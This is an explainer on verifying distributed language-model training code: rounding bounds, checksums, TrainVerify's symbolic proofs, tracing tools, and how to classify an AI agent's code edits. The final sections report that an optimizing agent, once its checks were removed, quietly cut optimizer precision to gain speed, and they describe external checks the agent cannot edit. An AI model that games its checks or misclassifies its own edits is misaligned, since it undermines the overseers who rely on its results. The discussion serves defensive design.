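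Tensor cores raise a further problem for rounding bounds because Nvidia does not fully document how they add. Shi's measurements suggest that they cut off excess digits instead of rounding, which can cause twice as large an error. In the matrix example, doubling the error of every addition would raise the bound from 0.03 to 0.06, still within the tolerance of 0.1, but a proof whose bound is closer to the tolerance could be wrong. Shi's measurements cover only the chips tested, and a new generation may behave differently.

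Even a perfect description of the chip would not cover a faulty one. A defective circuit or a stray particle can change a number during a calculation, and no proof about the program can prevent that. Software can detect many such faults with checksums. For example,

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows. The columns of the result add up to 62 and 72. Adding up the columns of the first matrix gives (4 6), and multiplying that by the second matrix also gives (62 72). If a fault turned the 43 into 47, the first column would add up to 66 and reveal the error. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the check takes about 0.05% as many arithmetic operations as the multiplication.

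With floating-point numbers, rounding usually makes the two sets of sums differ slightly, so the check needs a tolerance and misses faults smaller than that tolerance. Running a deterministic kernel twice and comparing every bit avoids the tolerance but doubles the computation. The two runs should use different chips, because a permanently damaged circuit can produce the same error both times.

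## TrainVerify and the checking of whole training programs

A training program can go wrong even if every kernel in it is correct, because a large run divides its work among thousands of GPUs and the program has to combine their results properly. With data parallelism, each GPU has a full copy of the model and a share of the training examples. With tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold part of a matrix. With pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a few of the model's layers. Large runs often use all three. GPUs often combine partial results through an all-reduce, which adds up one tensor from each GPU in a group and gives every GPU the total.

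Proving a kernel correct does not show that the program calls all-reduce where it should, or with the right group of GPUs. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao et al., 2025) reports 79 bugs in how three training systems divide and recombine work: 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. One Megatron-LM bug scaled the loss incorrectly, and developers and users discussed it for months before they pinpointed it.

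### A missing sum on two GPUs

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) defines distributed training as equivalent to single-device training if it produces the same sequence of weights, apart from rounding differences due to the order of addition. For a batch of B examples, each update must therefore use the average gradient

G = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B,

where gⱼ is the gradient from example j.

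Suppose a model has a single weight w and two training examples with targets a and b. The loss on each example is half the squared distance between w and the target, so the gradients are w − a and w − b, and their average is w − (a + b)/2. If two GPUs each process one example, they need an all-reduce to get this average. Without it, each GPU updates its own copy of w with its own gradient.

Let a = 3 and b = 1, and start from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. In the correct program, both copies move to 1 and then approach 2, where the average loss is 0.5. In the faulty program, the copies move to 1.5 and 0.5, then approach 3 and 1. Each copy eventually fits its own example perfectly, so the reported average loss falls to zero, lower than in the correct run. But if the program saves the first copy as the final model, that model's average loss over both examples is 1, twice that of the correct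 model.

In a real run, the GPUs get new examples at every step, so the copies can't memorize their share. Each copy learns from only part of the data, and the loss still falls.

A program can also perform the same sum twice. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fault in training code for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When eight GPUs shared a layer, some of its normalization weights received gradients eight times too large, because the program ran an all-reduce on a gradient that was already a total. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a constant factor of eight would mostly cancel out, making this kind of fault hard to see in the loss.

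### How TrainVerify checks a plan

TrainVerify takes the single-device model as the reference and treats the distributed version as a rewrite of it. The training framework nnScaler produces an execution plan, which lists every operation each GPU performs in one training step. TrainVerify represents the model and the plan as graphs of operations and runs both on symbols that stand for exact real numbers, as Volta does for kernels. PyTorch's own graph covers only the forward pass, so TrainVerify adds the backward pass, the weight update and measurements such as the size of the gradient.

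The plan must satisfy a condition for each tensor t in the single-device model. If the GPUs hold the parts t₁ to tₙ, then for every input x,

t(x) = t₁(x) ⊕ t₂(x) ⊕ … ⊕ tₙ(x).

The symbol ⊕ can mean joining the parts end to end, adding them up, or requiring them to be identical. A record called the lineage specifies which meaning applies to each tensor.

In the two-GPU example, each GPU holds an identical copy of the weight, so both GPUs' gradients must equal w − (a + b)/2. Without the all-reduce, the first GPU's gradient is w − a, which is correct only when a = b. An SMT solver would return a counterexample such as a = 3 and b = 1. A numerical test would miss the fault if both GPUs received the same data.

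The formulas for a complete model would be far too long for a solver, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages at tensors whose lineage it knows. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs correspond and proves that the outputs do. It can check many stages in parallel, even before it has finished checking the earlier stages they rely on, and the plan passes only if every stage does. The reasoning isn't circular because data flows through the stages in one direction.

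### Why small tensors are enough

A single stage may still contain millions of numbers, so TrainVerify replaces its tensors with much smaller ones. Most operations in a language model apply the same formula to different entries. In a matrix multiplication, each output entry combines one row with one column, and moving to the next entry shifts the row or column by a fixed amount.

Suppose f is such an operation in the single-device model and g is its distributed counterpart. The soundness argument has three steps:

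- If f and g agree on the first output entry for all inputs, they apply the same formula to the same inputs, up to a reordering that doesn't matter.
- If they also agree on the neighboring entries in every direction, the positions they read shift by the same amounts.
- A pattern with fixed shifts is determined by its starting point and those shifts, so f and g agree on every entry.

For example, suppose f doubles each entry of a list, while a faulty g sets every output entry to twice the first input entry. They agree on the first output entry but disagree on the second. TrainVerify therefore keeps at least two entries in every dimension that takes part in the computation, and another solver query finds the smallest compatible sizes.

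Sums need a separate argument. If two programs combine two numbers in the same way, and the order and grouping of the numbers don't matter, then by induction they agree on a sum of any length. Order and grouping don't affect a sum of real numbers but can change a floating-point sum, so the method depends on exact arithmetic.

The theorem does not cover an operation that changes its rule partway through a tensor, such as one that returns zero after the thousandth entry. It also does not cover embedding lookups and top-k selection, which Lu and colleagues handle separately. People also have to write the symbolic version of each operation and the rules for shrinking it, which took 32 hours for 40 operations.

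### Results on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Lu and colleagues verified plans for six models on one server with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory.

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 70B | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 512 | 2.4 hours |
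| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

Nine hours of verification is short compared with the weeks such models take to train. The verification time depends on the number of layers and on how the plan divides the work, but hardly at all on the size of the matrices.

The team also re-created 14 real bugs from the three training systems, and TrainVerify caught each one in under a minute. They inserted the bugs into nnScaler or its plans, so the test shows that the method catches such bugs, but not that it could have run on Megatron-LM, whose code does not provide the graph and lineage that TrainVerify needs.

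TrainVerify also found errors in nnScaler that its developers had not known about. In one, the plan divided a text among GPUs but did not divide the table of word positions to match, so the model would have treated each piece as the start of a new text. Two other kinds of error were harmless in the cases found.

nnScaler also generates the reference, as a plan for one GPU. If nnScaler misread the model's code, the same mistake could appear in both plans and the proof would still succeed. The proof also relies on the Z3 solver and 6,000 lines of Python being correct.

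Other tools prove plans correct by applying algebraic rules. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) uses equality saturation, a technique that applies many rules at once and keeps all the resulting expressions, grouping those it has shown to be equal. One possible rule is

AB = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂,

where A₁ and A₂ are the left and right halves of A, and B₁ and B₂ the top and bottom halves of B. If the single-device and distributed expressions end up in the same group, they are equal. A correct plan can fail this check if the list lacks a rule it needs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), which compares versions of a model written for different frameworks, tries to find new rules during the check.

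### Comparing the numbers inside two runs

A tester can also run the distributed program with its real kernels and compare its intermediate results with those of a trusted run. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) chose this approach for *TTrace* because they thought that tracing custom CUDA kernels symbolically was infeasible and that the algebra would take too much computation. TrainVerify avoids both problems by replacing each kernel with its formula and working in stages, but this means it cannot find a mistake inside a kernel.

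TTrace runs a small version of the model on one GPU and on several, with the same weights and data, then compares the tensors that enter and leave each part of the model. For a tensor A from the single-GPU reference run and the matching tensor B from the distributed run, the error is ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To set the tolerance, TTrace repeats the reference run with random changes to the input about as large as a rounding error. The differences between the two reference runs show how much each part of the model amplifies rounding errors.

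In one Megatron-LM bug, GPUs that shared the table of word embeddings looked up the wrong entries. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the reference by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds, from a single step. It detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM and a related Nvidia library. In the two cases the paper plots, the bugs caused errors about 100 times as large as rounding did, so the exact tolerance hardly mattered. A bug that caused smaller errors would be harder to distinguish from rounding.

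*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) avoids tolerances by requiring every bit to match. It computes a short fingerprint of each tensor during two runs and reports the first operation at which the fingerprints differ. ByteDance has used it to diagnose 20 bugs in production training.

In one of these cases, the gradients of a model training on about a thousand GPUs began to look odd after more than 3,000 steps, and expert developers ran experiments for five days and found nothing. The cause was a data race in a kernel that updates word embeddings, which corrupted a few rows when certain rare combinations of tokens appeared. The losses of the faulty and correct runs were identical at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081.

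The two runs must use the same data, random seeds and deterministic settings. Zhou and colleagues report that even runs on different frameworks can be made to match with some care. But a rewrite that regroups a sum will usually produce a different result at that sum, even if the rewrite is correct.

Both tools compare one piece of training code with another, so they can miss a mistake that appears in both pieces. This is a real risk for new models, whose code few people have tried. Plumbline, which Amazon uses in production, takes its references from outside the code under test, such as the model's official release. Across three frameworks and five models, it found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Comparisons of individual parts of training were the first to find 29 of the silent problems, while complete training runs found only one.

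Plumbline compares gradients and fails any part of the model whose error is more than four times the measured noise. Without known defects, errors reached 3.44 times the noise, while the defects it caught produced errors of at least 4.35 times the noise. These values are close together, so a slightly smaller defect could pass.

Comparing only the loss is less informative. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports that losses over a 1,000-step run had a correlation above 0.999997 with the baseline's. But a run whose loss was always 5% too high would have a correlation of exactly 1. The paper also compares gradients between a checking mode and the normal mode, and describes this as engineering verification rather than a complete proof of numerical equivalence.

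### What a proof about the plan leaves out

TrainVerify's proof holds for any batch of data, so it doesn't show whether the program loaded the right one. The training code for GLM-5.3-Flash left out of the loss the token that ends a reply, so the model did not learn when to stop. Wen and colleagues found this by comparing the program's tokens and labels with ones built from the official release. They also found resumed runs that did not continue from the right place in the data. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) describes a similar check, in which two independently written training programs must produce the same tokens from each record.

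Random numbers are another gap. Some models use dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. A proof can treat these choices as an input, but it then assumes that the GPUs make the same choices as the single-device model. If two GPUs hold different halves of a tensor and use the same seed by mistake, they drop the same positions in both halves.

The optimizer keeps its own data between steps, such as running averages of past gradients. TrainVerify models one update and supports only the simplest of the common ways to divide this data among GPUs. It does not check whether a program saves and restores this data correctly. In another GLM-5.3-Flash fault that Wen and colleagues describe, the optimizer lost its step count after a restart. Repeating a run without a restart changed the loss by no more than 0.02%, but the faulty restart shifted it by as much as 3.7%.

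Checking a program in exact arithmetic also misses changes of precision. In one setup that Wen and colleagues tested, the optimizer stored the weights in BF16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005. Near 0.02, BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases an update the size of the learning rate. Of the sampled weights that should have changed in one step, 92% stayed the same, while the loss looked normal. TrainVerify would accept this program because the program's formulas are correct.

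Finally, the proof assumes that everything below the plan works, including the kernels, the communication software and any compiler that translates the plan's operations. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) reports 23 previously unknown bugs that made PyTorch's compiler produce wrong results. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and gave 14 high priority.

Many silent faults lie in these gaps. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for testing models before training, examined 18 real silent training errors and judged that such a tool could not catch 15 of them, mostly because they arose in the surrounding code. The 18 errors come from a collection built for TrainCheck, a tool that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues designed to monitor training runs in progress (*Training with Confidence*, 2025). TrainCheck learns rules that hold in healthy runs and reports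 violations, and it detected 18 of 20 errors.

### Edits that are meant to change the result

All these checks assume that the new program should do the same thing as the old one, but many useful edits, such as a new optimizer, a lower precision or a different learning rate, are expected to produce different weights. For these edits, an equivalence checker can only confirm that the programs differ or, for a change of precision, wrongly treat them as the same. To find out whether the trained model is as good, the developer has to train models both ways and compare them.

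Such comparisons are noisy. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which identical training runs with fixed random seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. If the standard deviation between runs is one point and a team trains n models each way, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) points. Detecting a loss of half a point at two standard errors then takes 32 runs of each kind. That is too many for a large model, so teams have to use smaller models and hope the result carries over.

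*ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of check in turn. Its AI agents write a complete training program for one model and one type of chip. The program's recorded activations, gradients and optimizer data must first match those of a trusted framework bit for bit. One program that met this standard ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed. The agents may then regroup sums and fuse operations, as long as the loss and the trained model's test scores stay comparable. The final programs used the chips 4.7% to 33.2% more efficiently than the frameworks they replaced.

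To check quality, the team trained three models. For a model with one billion parameters, the average score over eight benchmarks was 38.2 with the AI-written program and 38.9 with the original framework. Differences on individual benchmarks ranged from −4.7 to +3.5 points. With only one run of each, these differences could be chance, and a real loss of a point or two could also go unnoticed.

### Sorting an AI's edits

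An edit preserves meaning if it would leave every weight update unchanged in exact arithmetic, given the same data and random choices, and if it does not store or compute any number at a lower precision than before. The table applies this definition to some common edits.

| Edit | Meaning | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work differently among GPUs | preserved | proof about the plan |
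| Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them | preserved | bitwise comparison |
| Fusing kernels or regrouping sums | preserved | proof about the kernel, with a test or bound for rounding |
| Storing optimizer data in 16 bits | changed | comparison of trained models |
| Skipping tokens when part of the model is overloaded | changed | comparison of trained models |
| New optimizer or learning rate | changed | comparison of trained models |

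Regrouping a sum can still harm training, as the biased rounding in FlashAttention did, so a long training run remains useful even for some edits that preserve the program's meaning.

An AI agent trying to speed up a program has an incentive to misclassify its own edits, so something outside the agent has to classify them. When He and colleagues removed their system of checks, the agent sped up training by cutting the optimizer's precision from 32 to 16 bits.

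*ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) describes such a system at Amazon, where an agent adjusts training settings for speed. Ordinary code compares the old and new settings and looks up each difference in a list that the agent can't edit. It rejects changes to the data, optimizer, loss or precision, and accepts those known to preserve the computation. It compares the settings that take effect, because one setting can silently alter another. For example, a flag that appears to affect only communication between GPUs also stops the program from adding up gradients in 32 bits.

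Changes that are not on the list are reported for people to review and undergo a second test, which requires the loss at the first training step to be within 5% of the original. Legitimate changes moved this loss by less than 2%, while shifting the labels by one token moved it by more than 150%. But the program computes the loss before it updates any weights, so the test cannot detect a missing sum over gradients. Fan and colleagues accept that subtle faults may pass, because they designed the system never to reject a valid speedup.

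A stricter system could assume that every edit changes the program's meaning until a proof or a comparison of gradients shows otherwise, but some valid speedups would then have to wait for expensive training runs. If the agent can rewrite code, the system would also have to compare each tensor's number format in both programs, since one line of code can lower the precision without changing any setting. If an edit combines a change that should preserve meaning with one that is meant to change it, such as a new division of the work with a new optimizer, the system should return it for the agent to split in two. Otherwise the intended change in the results could hide a mistake in the division.
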